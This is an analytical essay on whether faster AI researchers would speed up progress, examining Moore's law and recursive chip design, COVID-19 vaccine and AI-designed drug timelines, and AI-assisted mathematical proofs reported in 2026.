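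Research effort here is spending divided by wages, which treats the whole budget as if it had hired researchers. But research budgets also pay for equipment and materials, as the OECD points out. If the price of laboratory equipment rose faster than wages, the amount of research work done rose by less than 18-fold. Adjusting for wages also may not fully account for the fact that the last researcher hired is probably less productive than the average one.

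Ideas from other fields are also missing from the measure of research effort, and earlier comparisons of patents suggested that they matter a lot. Bloom and colleagues reply that outside help would make chip researchers look more productive, so it cannot explain why their productivity fell. This argument holds if the help stayed the same or grew. If chip companies had already used the most valuable ideas from chemistry and optics by the 1980s, some of the decline could reflect a shortage of new outside ideas.

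These problems make less difference to the model than the table suggests. Without the two rows for individual companies, the growth rates for effort range from 4.8% to 7.6% a year, which puts β between 0.14 and 0.22 times λ. The uncertainty about λ is much larger.

Another objection concerns the measure of progress. Equitable Growth's *Must-Read* questions the expectation that constant effort should produce constant percentage growth. Doubling the number of transistors on a modern chip means adding millions of times as many as a doubling did in 1971, so the need for more researchers is unsurprising. Measured by transistors added per unit of effort, productivity rose almost 200,000-fold.

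This objection is right that "harder to find" depends on what counts as one idea. But it does not change the model's predictions, because β already describes how the effort needed for a doubling changes as chips improve. Counting transistors instead would make the same history a rapid rise in productivity, but the effort needed for another doubling would be the same.

### Calendar years and researcher years

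Yudkowsky's 2008 essay *Sustained Strong Recursion* states Moore's law in two ways. In the first, computing power grows exponentially with calendar time; in the second, it grows exponentially with the time researchers have spent thinking, experimenting and building. Both versions fit the past equally well because the speed of human thought never changed.

If progress in chips depends on calendar time, transistor counts will keep doubling every two years regardless of who designs the chips. If it depends on researcher time, the doubling time will shrink in proportion to how much faster researchers think. Anyone who extends the historical trend to a world with AI researchers is assuming that progress depends on calendar time.

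Yudkowsky argues that chip progress depends on engineers' work rather than on calendar time, because engineers improve chips and the position of the planets does not. He asks whether minds running a million times faster than human ones, which would get through a year of thought in 31 seconds, would still need 18 months to design their next computer. The inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil once suggested to him that chips might become harder to improve at the same rate as machines become more intelligent, which would keep the calendar trend intact. That would be a strange coincidence, because difficulty in the Jones model depends on how advanced chips already are and would not jump merely because faster researchers had taken over.

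The argument is convincing against the view that progress depended only on calendar time, but it leaves out a third possibility, that the pace depended on both thought and physical work. Engineers also needed wafers, machines and factories, which took calendar time too. The historical record is equally compatible with any mix of the two.

### Engineers who run on the chips they make

Better chips could also make the researchers themselves faster or more numerous, if the researchers were computer programs. Solomonoff (1985), in *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, was an early attempt to work out the consequences. Ray Solomonoff, one of the founders of the field of AI, supposed that machines as capable as human computer scientists already existed and that somebody spent a fixed sum every year on buying more of them. The model has two equations:

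dc/dt = S × x

d(ln x)/dt = k × c

Here c is the size of the community of computer scientists, including the machines, and starts at 1. S is the yearly spending on new machines, and x is how much computing a dollar buys, which also starts at 1. In the first equation, the community grows faster when computing is cheaper. In the second, the cost of computing falls faster when the community is larger. Solomonoff set k at 0.173, so that a community of constant size would halve the cost of computing every four years.

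Each effect strengthens the other, and in the equations the community reaches infinite size in a finite time. If a year's spending could buy a tenth of the original community at the starting price, that takes about 11 years. With a tenth of that spending, it takes about 21 years. Solomonoff took the infinity as a sign that the equations stop being valid, but still thought it very likely that the community would grow at least 100-fold in those 11 years.

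Solomonoff's machines add to the number of researchers, while Yudkowsky's 2008 essay describes researchers who speed up. The engineers are uploads, or software copies of human brains, running on the chips their own company produces. Their customers and investors are uploads too, and robots let them build and experiment faster as the chips improve. The chips double in speed after every 18 months as the researchers experience time.

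The first doubling takes 18 calendar months. The engineers then run twice as fast, so they fit their next 18 months of work into nine. After that they run four times as fast and need 4.5 months. Each doubling takes half as long as the one before, so the total is:

18 + 9 + 4.5 + 2.25 + … = 18 / (1 − ½) = 36 months

Infinitely many doublings would fit into three years, or into 26 months if the engineers moved to faster chips continuously instead of waiting for each doubling. Yudkowsky's calculus version has the same form. If y is the researcher time that has passed and chip speed grows as e^y, then dy/dt = e^y, and the solution y = −ln(C − t) becomes infinite at the finite time C.

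Yudkowsky thought that physical limits would eventually stop progress before it reached infinite speed, and that there might be long delays before then. But faster engineers would get through those delays in less calendar time. If they were already 64 times faster, a ten-year search for a difficult breakthrough would take about eight weeks.

Falling research productivity slows the process but does not prevent it. Companies sustained the historical pace by hiring more researchers, but the number of uploads might stay fixed. In that case, with β at 0.2, each doubling requires about 15% more researcher time than the last. The engineers' speed also doubles each time, so the successive doublings take 18, 10.3, 5.9 months and so on, for a total of about 42 months instead of 36.

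### Adding physical work that cannot go faster

The assumption about robots matters much more. Suppose 12 of the original 18 months are thought and computing, which speed up as the chips get faster, and the other six are physical work, which does not.

| Generation | Everything speeds up | Six months are fixed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18 months | 18 months |
| 2 | 9 | 12 |
| 3 | 4.5 | 9 |
| 4 | 2.25 | 7.5 |
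| Limit | 0 | 6 |

Because six months of each generation are fixed, progress per year can at most triple, which is the limit under Amdahl's law when thought takes two thirds of the time. Three years are enough for only two complete doublings and most of a third doubling.

Yudkowsky accepts that if robots and sensors are the bottleneck, the calculation should use the rate at which they improve instead of the rate for chips. Fast engineers would have a strong reason to work on faster equipment, and they could shorten the six months by replacing slow machines and stopping wafers from queuing. But some steps depend on how quickly atoms move through silicon or a film grows on its surface, and engineers could speed these up only by finding a different way to do them.

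### Whether better computers already helped Intel

Chip engineers have used computers for decades, but Yudkowsky doubted some people's argument that faster chips were therefore already speeding up Moore's law. In the 2008 essay he guessed that a doubling would take perhaps 19 months instead of 18 if Intel's engineers had to use computers from 1998, and about 17 if they had computers from 2018. He reasoned that Intel probably spent little on computers compared with salaries and factories. Engineers who use faster chips are still limited by how fast they think, whereas engineers whose minds ran on the chips would think faster too.

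A commenter on *Sustained Strong Recursion* objected that engineers could not have simulated a modern research chip on 1998 hardware, and that better simulations had made it possible to shrink chip features from 65 to 45 nanometres. Yudkowsky replied that Intel could have linked many slow computers at a cost still small for the company, although he accepted that simulating the physics of new chip technologies might be a real obstacle.

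Another commenter, who had worked at Intel, including two years in process engineering, thought Yudkowsky's guess was wrong. Writing software to spread simulations over many processors was difficult, and few people could do it. The commenter estimated that computers from ten years in the future could make each design cycle hundreds of times shorter, but expected them to have much less effect on process development because it required so many physical experiments. The manufacturing process limits how many transistors fit on a chip.

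This account seems more credible than Yudkowsky's guess about design because it came from someone who had seen the work. But it partly supports him on Moore's law in the strict sense. Much faster computers would have given Intel more designs to choose from, or more thorough ones, without necessarily putting more transistors on each chip.

Computer design tools also complicate the idea that researchers always worked at the same speed. A former Intel employee noted that design cycles had stayed about the same length while chips became hundreds of times more complex. Engineers could not have kept up unaided, so computers must have taken over a growing share of the work. Some of the productivity that Bloom and colleagues attribute to researchers came from these tools, and without them research productivity would have fallen more steeply.

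### What the thought experiment leaves out

The economist Robin Hanson, who debated these questions with Yudkowsky in 2008, called the model "extremely stark" because it omitted things that even the simplest standard models of economic growth include. He also argued that nobody had shown that AI would work this way. Two things can help each other grow without the growth accelerating, so a feedback loop alone is not enough to show that growth would accelerate.

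Yudkowsky agreed that the scenario was unrealistic and had offered it to illustrate how much difference it makes when researchers run on the chips they produce. Hanson himself pointed out years later, defending one of his own models, that every model leaves things out. But this model's most striking result, an infinite speedup, depends on what it omits. Adding a few months of fixed physical work reduces the speedup to threefold.

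Capital is another omission. An advanced chip factory cost about $14 billion in 2015, and the cost had been doubling roughly every four years. If each generation needs a new factory, a company that moves from a two-year to a six-month generation has to spend $28 billion a year on factories instead of $7 billion. It also has less time to earn the money back before the next generation makes its chips obsolete. In Yudkowsky's scenario, customers speed up along with the engineers and buy chips faster. If only the engineers were faster, the company would have to get that money from customers who still replace their computers every few years.

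## Vaccines and drugs, where testing takes longer than design

Design time and testing time are easier to separate for vaccines than for chips, because chip engineers alternate between thinking and testing. Scientists settled the design of Moderna's COVID-19 vaccine in three days. Making it, testing it and getting it authorized took another 11 months.

### From genetic sequence to authorisation

The vaccine contains messenger RNA (mRNA), a molecule that carries instructions for making a protein, in this case the spike that the coronavirus uses to enter cells. After an injection, some of the person's cells make the spike, and the immune system develops antibodies against it. The spike changes shape when the virus fuses with a cell, and antibodies protect better if they match the earlier shape. *SARS-CoV-2 mRNA Vaccine Design Enabled by Prototype Pathogen Preparedness* (Corbett, Edwards and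 colleagues, 2020) describes how scientists at Moderna and the US National Institutes of Health locked the spike in that earlier shape by replacing two of the units in its chain. They made the change on a computer within 24 hours of the release of the virus's genetic sequence, without new experiments to check it.

The table starts from that release, on 10 January 2020. Most of the early dates come from an announcement by Moderna (2020).

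| Stage | End date | Days |
|---|---|---|
| Settling the vaccine's sequence | 13 January | 3 |
| Making the first batch for human trials | 7 February | 25 |
| Testing and shipping the batch | 24 February | 17 |
| Preparing to give the first dose | 16 March | 21 |
| First trial, until the second began | 29 May | 74 |
| Early trials, until the efficacy trial began | 27 July | 59 |
| Efficacy trial, until the first results | 16 November | 112 |
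| Final analysis and request for authorisation | 30 November | 14 |
| Review by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) | 18 December | 18 |

Design took three of the programme's 343 days, so by Amdahl's law, designing the vaccine instantly would have sped up the programme by less than 1%.

People also had to think at other stages, for example to analyse the early trials, plan the large one and review the results. If this work filled half of the 133 days between the first dose and the efficacy trial, and all 18 days of the FDA's review, then thinking took about 88 days including the three days of design, or a quarter of the total. Doing all of it instantly would have delivered the vaccine in about eight and a half months instead of eleven.

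### Why thought could not shorten the efficacy trial

More than 30,000 people joined the efficacy trial, according to NIAID's *Promising Interim Results from Clinical Trial of NIH-Moderna COVID-19 Vaccine* (2020). Half received the vaccine and half a placebo. The researchers then had to wait for participants to catch COVID-19 in their daily lives. The first results came from 95 cases, 90 in the placebo group and five in the vaccine group. Since the groups were the same size, the vaccine had prevented about 1 − 5/90, or 94%, of cases. The researchers could not have calculated this in August, because most of those 95 people had not yet fallen ill.

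The wait depended on how common the disease was. People in the placebo group fell ill at a rate of about 56 per 1,000 a year, or about 16 a week among 15,000 people, so 90 cases would take five or six weeks to accumulate. If infections had been a tenth as common, the same number of cases would have taken about a year. According to BioPharma-Reporter's *Moderna's COVID-19 vaccine reports 94.5% efficacy* (2020), Moderna had planned its first analysis at 53 cases, but infections rose so quickly that there were 95 cases by the time it took place.

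A larger trial would have collected cases faster, and fewer cases are needed to show that a very good vaccine works. If a vaccine does nothing, each case is equally likely to occur in either group, and the chance that at most one of 20 cases occurs in the vaccine group is about 1 in 50,000. So 20 cases could have shown that a vaccine this effective worked, although not exactly how well.

Checking for side effects set another minimum on the length of the trial. *Emergency Use Authorization of Covid Vaccines* (Krause and Gruber, 2020), published in October 2020 by two FDA officials, describes the agency's requirement that at least half the vaccinated participants be two months past their final dose. Side effects that a vaccine could plausibly cause generally start within six weeks, and doctors need some time after that to evaluate them. Participants in Moderna's trial received their two doses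 28 days apart, so the trial would have needed about 89 days even if everyone had joined on the first day. Moderna requested authorisation after 126 days, so faster recruitment could have saved about five weeks at most.

The two months of safety data required in 2020 reflected a judgement about acceptable risk. The FDA generally requires six months for a full licence, and some trials of shingles vaccines followed people for a median of more than three years. Regulators could have accepted less in 2020, but faster thinking would not have made side effects appear sooner.

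Better knowledge can sometimes replace a slow test. If scientists know what level of antibodies protects people, they can measure antibodies a few weeks after vaccination instead of waiting to see who gets infected. In 2022 the FDA authorised updated COVID-19 boosters using antibody data and the record of the original vaccines, without another large efficacy trial. Researchers could also have deliberately infected vaccinated volunteers in 2020, which would have shown within weeks whether the vaccine worked. But this would have exposed the volunteers to a dangerous disease, and researchers would still have needed safety data from thousands of other people.

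### How money and urgency saved years

Developing a vaccine normally takes ten years or more, according to *Vaccine Development*, a guide from the US Government Accountability Office (GAO). GAO's *Operation Warp Speed* (2021) examines how six companies in the American vaccine programme went faster. The government had committed about $13 billion to the programme by the end of 2020.

Vaccines normally go through three phases of human trials. Phase 1 tests safety in a small group, phase 2 tests more people and often compares doses, and phase 3 tests efficacy in thousands. The companies overlapped these phases. Every company that had begun phase 3 by January 2021 did so before completing phase 1. At least half had also started human trials before finishing certain animal studies, relying on data from similar vaccines or running the studies alongside the trials.

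One company told GAO that it would normally take six months to review phase 2 data before starting phase 3. For COVID-19 it took three weeks. Reviewing data is mostly thinking, and faster thinking can't explain a ninefold speedup, so most of the usual six months is probably spent waiting for meetings and for people who are busy with other projects. This supports Blekhman's view that institutions cause much of the delay in biomedical research. AI could shorten some of these waits, but in 2020 making the work a priority was enough to shorten them.

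Companies also manufactured vaccines on a large scale before they knew whether the vaccines worked. A failed trial would have meant throwing the doses away, and the government took on some of that financial risk. Even so, supply was short after authorisation. By the end of January 2021, companies had released 63.7 million doses, about a third of the 200 million due by the end of March. Too few factories could fill vials, and one manufacturer waited 4 to 12 weeks for materials that had previously shipped within a week.

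### Mumps and malaria

The previous record was about four years, for the mumps vaccine. *Mumps* (Prabhu, 2022) describes how Maurice Hilleman, who ran vaccine research at the drug company Merck, took a throat swab from his five-year-old daughter when she caught the disease in 1963. To weaken the virus, he grew it in a fertilised hen's egg, moved it to another egg, and later moved it to chick cells. With each move the virus became better at infecting chickens and worse at infecting people. The steps had to be done in order because each one needed virus from the step before, and a more skilled scientist could not have made the virus grow faster. Merck began selling the vaccine in 1967.

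Looser ethical rules probably saved some time. Hilleman's colleagues first tested the vaccine on mentally disabled children in state institutions, and parents in the wider trial gave consent on small index cards. Regulators would not allow such a trial today, so some of the extra time modern trials take goes to protecting participants.

mRNA vaccines avoid a slow biological process that Hilleman's method required at the design stage, and they are also faster to produce. Corbett and colleagues write that preparing cells and producing a protein vaccine for human trials typically takes more than a year, whereas an mRNA vaccine takes weeks. Research can therefore save time by inventing methods that avoid slow physical steps, even though it can't make those steps run faster.

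The World Health Organization approved the first malaria vaccine in October 2021, 34 years after its creation. Knowable Magazine reports that researchers created it in 1987 after years of trying out fragments of one of the parasite's proteins. The first trials in adults came in 1995, and dozens more followed. Gavi's *It Took 35 years to Get a Malaria Vaccine. Why?* attributes the delay partly to the parasite's complex biology and partly to a lack of urgency and funding.

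Malaria mostly kills people in poor countries, so a company could not expect to earn much from a vaccine. Works in Progress' *Why we didn't get a malaria vaccine sooner* (2023) recommends advance market commitments, in which governments or charities promise to buy a vaccine if somebody develops it. The comparison with COVID-19 suggests that money could have saved many years. Moderna took 66 days to get from a genetic sequence to a first human dose, while the malaria vaccine's first adult trials began eight years after it was created. Malaria's harder biology explains some of that gap, since the parasite has thousands of proteins and changes form during its life.

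### The decades before the three-day design

Scientists could design Moderna's COVID-19 vaccine in three days because they already knew how to deliver mRNA and how to stabilise a coronavirus spike protein. That earlier research took far longer than the human trials. Experimenters had used fatty bubbles to carry mRNA into cells in 1989, and the vaccine's trials in 2020 took only about 2% of the time that had passed since then.

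One obstacle to mRNA vaccines was that the human body has defences that attack foreign RNA, because many viruses consist of RNA and protein. According to Scientific American, early mRNA vaccines failed because the body destroyed the RNA before it could produce a response. The biochemist Katalin Karikó had the idea of modifying the RNA's building blocks to avoid this, and in 2005 she and the immunologist Drew Weissman published evidence that it worked. Moderna's vaccine uses a later version of this modification.

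That was partly due to a shortage of ideas, which faster researchers might have relieved. But few people were working on the problem. The Institute for Progress lists doubt that mRNA vaccines would ever be practical as the first of three main causes of delay. DNA vaccines had disappointed researchers in the 1990s, and many people thought mRNA was too fragile to manufacture in bulk. Universities, funders and companies therefore took little interest. Karikó's grant applications failed, and the University of Pennsylvania demoted her in 1995. A faster thinker in her position would still have needed money for cells, mice and equipment, though quicker results might have won over the sceptics sooner.

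Work on the spike went faster. Corbett and colleagues had chosen MERS, a coronavirus disease first identified in 2012, as a model for related viruses. They found that replacing two amino acids stabilised its spike, and that mRNA for the altered spike protected mice from a lethal infection. The same change worked for the new virus in 2020. Moderna had also started human trials of nine other vaccines for infectious diseases, so it already had a factory and safety data.

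Much of the thinking behind the COVID-19 vaccine had therefore taken place before anyone needed it. Corbett and colleagues propose similar preparation for the 24 other families of viruses known to infect people. Automated research could help, because this work can be done before an outbreak.

### What AlphaFold changed

AlphaFold, an AI system from Google DeepMind, has automated part of biology by predicting the shapes of proteins. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape, which largely determines what it does. Finding the shape by experiment can take months or years. In a competition that tests predictions against newly measured structures, the best methods scored around 60% in the 2010s, and AlphaFold's second version scored in the high 80s to low 90s in 2020. By then, fifty years of laboratory work had produced about 170,000 structures, according to *Does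 AI speed up research?* by futureecon and Iyer. There are now more than 200 million predicted structures.

That is over a thousand times as many structures, but biology has not sped up nearly that much. futureecon and Iyer note that researchers use the predictions to choose which experiments to run, while the laboratory work of producing the proteins stayed the same. In 2025, the Innovation Growth Lab, which studies innovation policy, found that researchers who used AlphaFold submitted over 40% more new experimental structures, and that research linked to it was twice as likely to be cited in clinical articles. Some of the difference may reflect which researchers chose to use AlphaFold, but even a 40% gain in a field's laboratory output would be large.

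The gain is also concentrated in one area. *Using AI gives researchers a career boost*, on sciencenews.dk, quotes Fengli Xu of Tsinghua University, who asks lecture audiences whether AlphaFold would help their own research. Few raise their hands, but 80% to 90% say yes when Xu offers a junior PhD student instead. Most projects apparently involve more kinds of work than predicting protein shapes.

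Knowing a protein's shape can help a chemist find a molecule that sticks to it, but does not show whether blocking the protein would treat the disease or whether the molecule would damage the liver. The FDA approved about 50 new drugs a year shortly before and shortly after AlphaFold's success. This is weak evidence that AlphaFold made no difference, because most drugs that chemists began designing in 2021 would still be in trials.

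### An AI-designed drug in trials

Rentosertib, from Insilico Medicine, is among the AI-designed drugs furthest along in development. It is intended to treat idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs and often kills within a few years. One AI system identified the protein TNIK as a target, and another designed molecules to block it. The approximate dates below come from the company's announcements.

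| Stage | Dates | Months |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the target and designing the drug | August 2019 to February 2021 | 18 |
| Further laboratory and animal tests | To November 2021 | 9 |
| Trials in healthy volunteers | To January 2023 | 14 |
| Preparing the first trial in patients | To June 2023 | 5 |
| First trial in patients | To November 2024 | 17 |

Insilico says the first stage usually takes two and a half to four years, so AI may have saved one to two and a half years. The 18 months still included making dozens of molecules and testing them in the laboratory. Design took 29% of the 63 months, so instant design would have made the programme at most 1.4 times as fast. If a larger trial and the regulators' review take another four years, design's share falls to about a sixth.

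In the first trial in patients, 71 people took the drug or a placebo for 12 weeks. Lung capacity rose by an average of 98 millilitres in the 18 people on the highest daily dose, and fell by 20 in the placebo group. The whole trial took 17 months, just over six times as long as each person's treatment. Most of the extra time was spent finding patients, waiting for the last of them to finish and analysing the results. Better recruitment could shorten that, as it did for COVID-19, but fewer people can volunteer to test a drug for a rare disease.

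### More hypotheses than laboratories can test

If AI speeds up thinking more than testing, untested ideas should pile up. For *AI in Science: Early Insights* (September 2026), a study by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT FutureTech, Codreanu and colleagues surveyed 637 scientists in the United States and Britain. The scientists said AI saved them an average of nearly seven hours a week, and nearly half used it every day. About 41% said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, while about 25% said it had shrunk. Codreanu and colleagues conclude that as earlier stages of research get easier, the bottleneck moves to later ones, such as testing and checking. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026) also describes validation as the new bottleneck.

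A backlog of untested hypotheses can grow even when testing speeds up. Suppose a laboratory thinks of ten hypotheses a month and tests eight, so its backlog grows by two a month. If AI raises these numbers to 30 and 12, the backlog grows by 18 a month, even though the laboratory is testing 50% more hypotheses than before.

A longer list of ideas is useful if scientists can tell which are best. Blekhman describes Robin, an AI system from the nonprofit laboratory FutureHouse that identified a possible treatment for a common cause of blindness. A commenter on Blekhman's essay pointed out that Robin had proposed testing candidates on fresh retinal cells, but the laboratory used a standard cell line because it was quicker and easier to get. The commenter suggested testing a few low-ranked candidates alongside the top ones. If the top ones did no better, the AI's ranking would add little.

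### Fewer failed trials

Better predictions of which drugs will work could speed up medicine even if each trial takes as long as before, because about nine in ten drugs that enter human trials never reach the market. If each attempt to treat a disease takes six years and has a 10% chance of success, and researchers need the result of one attempt to plan the next, they will need ten attempts on average, or 60 years. Raising the chance to 20% cuts the average to 30 years. If companies instead run many attempts at once, the same improvement doubles the number of successful drugs, but each one still takes six years.

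Some evidence suggests that AI improves a drug's odds of getting through clinical trials. *How successful are AI-discovered drugs in clinical trials?* (Jayatunga et al., 2024) found that 21 of 24 AI-discovered drugs (88%) had succeeded in phase 1, compared with a historical rate of 40% to 65%. If later phases kept their usual success rates, the share of drugs that get through all the trials would roughly double.

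In phase 2, the first serious test of whether a drug works in patients, four of ten drugs developed with AI succeeded, which is close to the historical average. Ten drugs are too few to estimate the success rate precisely, since the result is compatible with a true rate from about 12% to 74%. So far, AI seems better at designing safe molecules than at choosing which protein to target.

Choosing better targets appears possible. Minikel and colleagues (2024) found in *Refining the impact of genetic evidence on clinical success* that drugs were 2.6 times as likely to succeed if human genetic evidence linked their target to the disease. Much of that evidence comes from comparing the genes and medical records of large numbers of people, which AI can do quickly once somebody has collected the data.

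## Mathematics in 2026, where research needs no experiments

Terence Tao notes in *Math 2.0* (2026) that a proof requires no experiment or real-world data, so in principle somebody could find and check one with pen, paper and a few textbooks. When a mathematical problem stays open for decades, nearly all of that time is spent thinking about it or waiting for somebody to think about it. This means that p in Amdahl's law, the fraction of research time that faster thinking could shorten, is close to 1.

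In 2026 AI solved many mathematical problems. Because mathematics research needs no experiments, this is the closest thing to a clean test of whether human research speed was the bottleneck. The AI systems run in large data centres, so automated mathematics does need equipment, but people could have found proofs without it.

### Five problems that AI helped to solve

| Problem | Time open | Outcome in 2026 | AI's part |
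|---|---|---|---|
| Unit distance conjecture | 80 years (since 1946) | Disproved in May | An OpenAI model found the counterexample on its own |
| Jacobian conjecture | 87 years (since 1939) | Disproved in July for three or more dimensions | Anthropic's Claude worked towards the counterexample with a mathematician |
| Unique Games Conjecture | 24 years (since 2002) | Proved in October | An OpenAI model produced the proof |
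| Minimum spanning trees in linear time | Decades | Solved in November | An OpenAI model had the main ideas, and three people checked and simplified them |
| Riemann hypothesis | 167 years (since 1859) | Proved in November | A mathematician guided the approach, then Claude outpaced him |

Paul Erdős asked in 1946 how many pairs among n points on a flat surface can lie exactly one unit apart, and conjectured that the number grows only slightly faster than n. Quanta Magazine (2026) reports that an OpenAI model found a counterexample using ideas from a distant branch of mathematics, and that people substantially improved on it within weeks. In Ars Technica's *An OpenAI model solved a famous math problem* (2026), the mathematician Daniel Litt calls the model's result the first an AI had produced autonomously that he found exciting in itself.

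The Jacobian conjecture is about polynomial functions that turn one list of numbers into another of the same length. The Jacobian determinant measures how much such a function stretches volume near each point. The conjecture was that if the determinant is the same non-zero number everywhere, another polynomial function can undo the first. In July Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, posted a counterexample in three variables. According to Monash Lens' *‘hello there the jacobian conjecture is false thanx’*, the function's determinant is always −2, but it sends several inputs to the same output, so no function can undo it. The two-variable case is still open.

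In a unique game, each constraint links two variables so that the value of one determines the value of the other. Subhash Khot conjectured that it is NP-hard (roughly, no fast method should exist) to tell games in which almost all the constraints can hold at once from games in which almost none can. The conjecture implies that for many optimisation problems, even slightly beating a standard approximation is NP-hard. On 6 October, OpenAI released a proof of the conjecture as one of 372 results, which the computer scientist Scott Aaronson describes in *The Mathocalypse* (2026).

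A minimum spanning tree is the set of links with the lowest total weight that connects every point in a network. The best earlier method that made no random choices took time proportional to n × α(n), where n is the size of the network and α grows so slowly that it stays below 5 for any network people could build. The new method takes time proportional to n. Aaronson (2026), in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, quotes the three researchers' statement that the main ideas "were entirely generated by AI".

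The Riemann hypothesis concerns how evenly the prime numbers are spread. If every number x had an independent 1 in ln(x) chance of being prime, the expected number of primes up to a trillion would be about 37.6 billion. The true number differs from that by only about 38,000. The hypothesis implies that, for primes up to n, this error never grows much faster than the square root of n. Alpöge released the proof on 20 November.

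### How a computer checks a proof

Alpöge's proof came as about 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which people or AI systems can write proofs for a computer to check. Reading it at one line a second for eight hours a day would take more than a year and a half. Instead, a small program called Lean's kernel checks that each step follows from earlier ones under fixed rules. The main remaining risks are that the code could state a different theorem from the one people have in mind, or that the kernel could have a bug.

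The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) explains how volunteers checked both the statement and the proof of Alpöge's theorem within a day. Number theorists had already vetted a statement of the hypothesis in Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics, and two independent tools confirmed that the theorem matched it exactly. Several checkers, written by different people in different programming languages, then accepted the proof. Two of these checkers have formal proofs that they cannot accept a false proof.

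Aaronson (2026) acknowledges in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* that kernel bugs have in the past let people prove that 0 = 1. But he notes that no AI result with a Lean certificate had needed to be retracted, while several without one had been.

### Speed, numbers, breadth or better ideas

For at least part of the 167 years between the Riemann hypothesis and its proof, mathematicians were missing more than one idea. Alpöge describes the proof as a descendant of an argument that Sergei Stepanov published in 1969, and it draws on a great deal of other theory that did not exist in 1859. Those prerequisites were themselves mathematics, so faster mathematicians could have reached each of them sooner. Faster physicists in the 1930s, by contrast, would still have needed somebody to purify germanium before they could build a transistor. If all mathematicians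 since 1859 had thought, learned and shared results 50 times faster, the same history would have taken about three and a half years.

It is less clear that AI's contribution was speed. In August, Anthropic's staff asked Claude to attempt the Riemann hypothesis. Claude failed, but improved on a known result about the zeta function, which is central to the hypothesis. Axios' *AI is changing math* (2026) reports that this took a day and a half and used about 60 subagents (copies of the model working on parts of the task) and 31 million tokens (words or pieces of words).

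That is roughly 23 million words, which would take one person about 2,600 hours to say aloud. The 60 subagents averaged about 43 hours' worth of speech each in 36 hours. If they all ran throughout, each produced text only slightly faster than people talk, and most of the gain came from running many of them without a break. If only a few ran at a time, each was much faster. Word count is only a rough measure of how much thinking was done.

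A shortage of researchers probably explains some delays but not the longest ones. Generations of mathematicians wanted to prove the Riemann hypothesis, so a few more might have made little difference. Less famous problems got far less attention. In *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition*, Yuen (2026) recalls spending a couple of years of graduate school on a problem that an OpenAI model solved in August. The complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz spent about two years on minimum spanning trees. In *The technical debt of AI-generated mathematics*, Cohn (2026) says that many open problems are questions nobody has tried to answer. More people, or faster ones, could have solved some of those long ago.

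The evidence that breadth of knowledge matters is clearer. The unit distance counterexample combined two distant fields, and Alpöge writes that the Riemann proof contains "an astounding amount of mathematics". He had planned since his student days to work on the problem decades later, and tried to learn every tool that might be relevant, but the proof uses a part of the theory of automorphic forms (highly symmetric functions) that he says he has little mastery of. A team of specialists could have covered all the fields, but someone would still have had to notice that an idea from one would help in another. Breadth also depends partly on speed, since a person who learned 50 times faster could master many more fields in a career.

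Some of the ideas also seem to have been better, or at least stranger, than the ones people were trying. Alpöge found a simple setting where two different ideas worked together, and guided Claude to a similar situation for the real problem. Claude then proposed a step so unexpected that he thought it would make other mathematicians "fall out of their chairs". Moshkovitz, who had worked towards the Unique Games Conjecture for many years, told Aaronson that the proof uses a "completely new bizarre code", unlike those researchers had been using. Tao (2026), in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample*, thinks it highly unlikely that brute force would have found that function. But an AI system may try thousands of ideas and report only the one that worked, so a brilliant step could still come from a long search.

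Anthropic and OpenAI released proofs of another famous conjecture, VP ≠ VNP, on the same day in November. The conjecture is an algebraic relative of the P versus NP problem and had been open since the late 1970s. Aaronson found the two proofs similar, from what little he understood. As with the transistor, two teams reached the same result at about the same time once the prerequisites were in place, and here the missing prerequisite was probably a good enough model. The shared release date is weaker evidence of simultaneous discovery than it looks, though, because OpenAI released its proof a few hours after Anthropic and may have had it ready for some time.

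### What the solved problems leave out

Companies announce the problems their models solve but seldom list the ones the models fail on. Tao says that most problems at the frontier of mathematics remain unsolved even with massive spending on computing. The solved problems may therefore be ones that happened to suit AI, which would make them weak evidence of how quickly it could solve a problem chosen in advance.

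Yudkowsky, whom Mowshowitz (2026) quotes in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, thinks this doubt was reasonable until November. People had named the Riemann hypothesis for decades as the result to watch for, and a week before the proof, forecasters still expected to wait until 2035. The Millennium Prize Problems are also a short list of known length. Six were still open at the start of 2026, and by the end of November AI had solved at least two of them, the Riemann hypothesis and the Navier–Stokes problem about the equations of fluid flow, which De Toffoli and Duede (2026) discuss in *After Math*. That is hard to explain by selection alone, although P versus NP, also on the list, remained open.

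People also still chose many of the questions. *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture* (Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz, 2026) notes that Alpöge credited a colleague, Akhil Mathew, with prompting the question. Alpöge was hardly a typical user, since he had spent a decade on related calculations, according to Fortune (2026). But Tao finds that people without special expertise increasingly get solutions to open problems. Human guidance evidently helped with the Riemann hypothesis, but the unit distance result suggests it is not always necessary.

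Mathematics is also unusually well suited to AI. Tao gives three reasons: anyone can verify a proof objectively, the work is entirely digital, and there is a huge literature to learn from. A model in training can attempt a problem many times and get reliable feedback on which attempts succeeded. Few other fields offer such feedback, and Tao describes AI's performance as far worse where tasks are subjective, depend on the real world or have little data. This gap also matters for the parts of AI research that are harder to check. The results of 2026 are therefore good evidence that thought was the bottleneck in mathematics, but weaker evidence that AI can do the thinking that other fields need.

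### Understanding and judging the results

The day after OpenAI released its 372 results, Aaronson wrote that humans had apparently understood almost none of the proofs. He expects mathematicians will probably take years to work out the ideas behind the Riemann proof for themselves, because they "move only at biological speeds". Alpöge's timeline starts on 6 October, 45 days before he released the proof. If understanding it takes two years, finding it took only about 6% of the combined time, so an even faster AI would save very little time.

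Bad writing is part of the problem. Alpöge released only the Lean code because the written version ran to more than 250,000 unreadable pages. According to Quanta Magazine, he had announced in August that the six-dimensional sphere has a complex structure (a consistent way to describe it with complex numbers), in a paper of nearly 100 pages that the mathematician Mohammed Abouzaid called "so poorly written". Short results can also be hard to understand. Anyone who knows some algebra can check the Jacobian counterexample, but in *Jacobian Conjecture*, Zepeda-Rodriguez, Kreinovich and Nguyen could explain only which terms appear in it, not why those terms have their particular coefficients.

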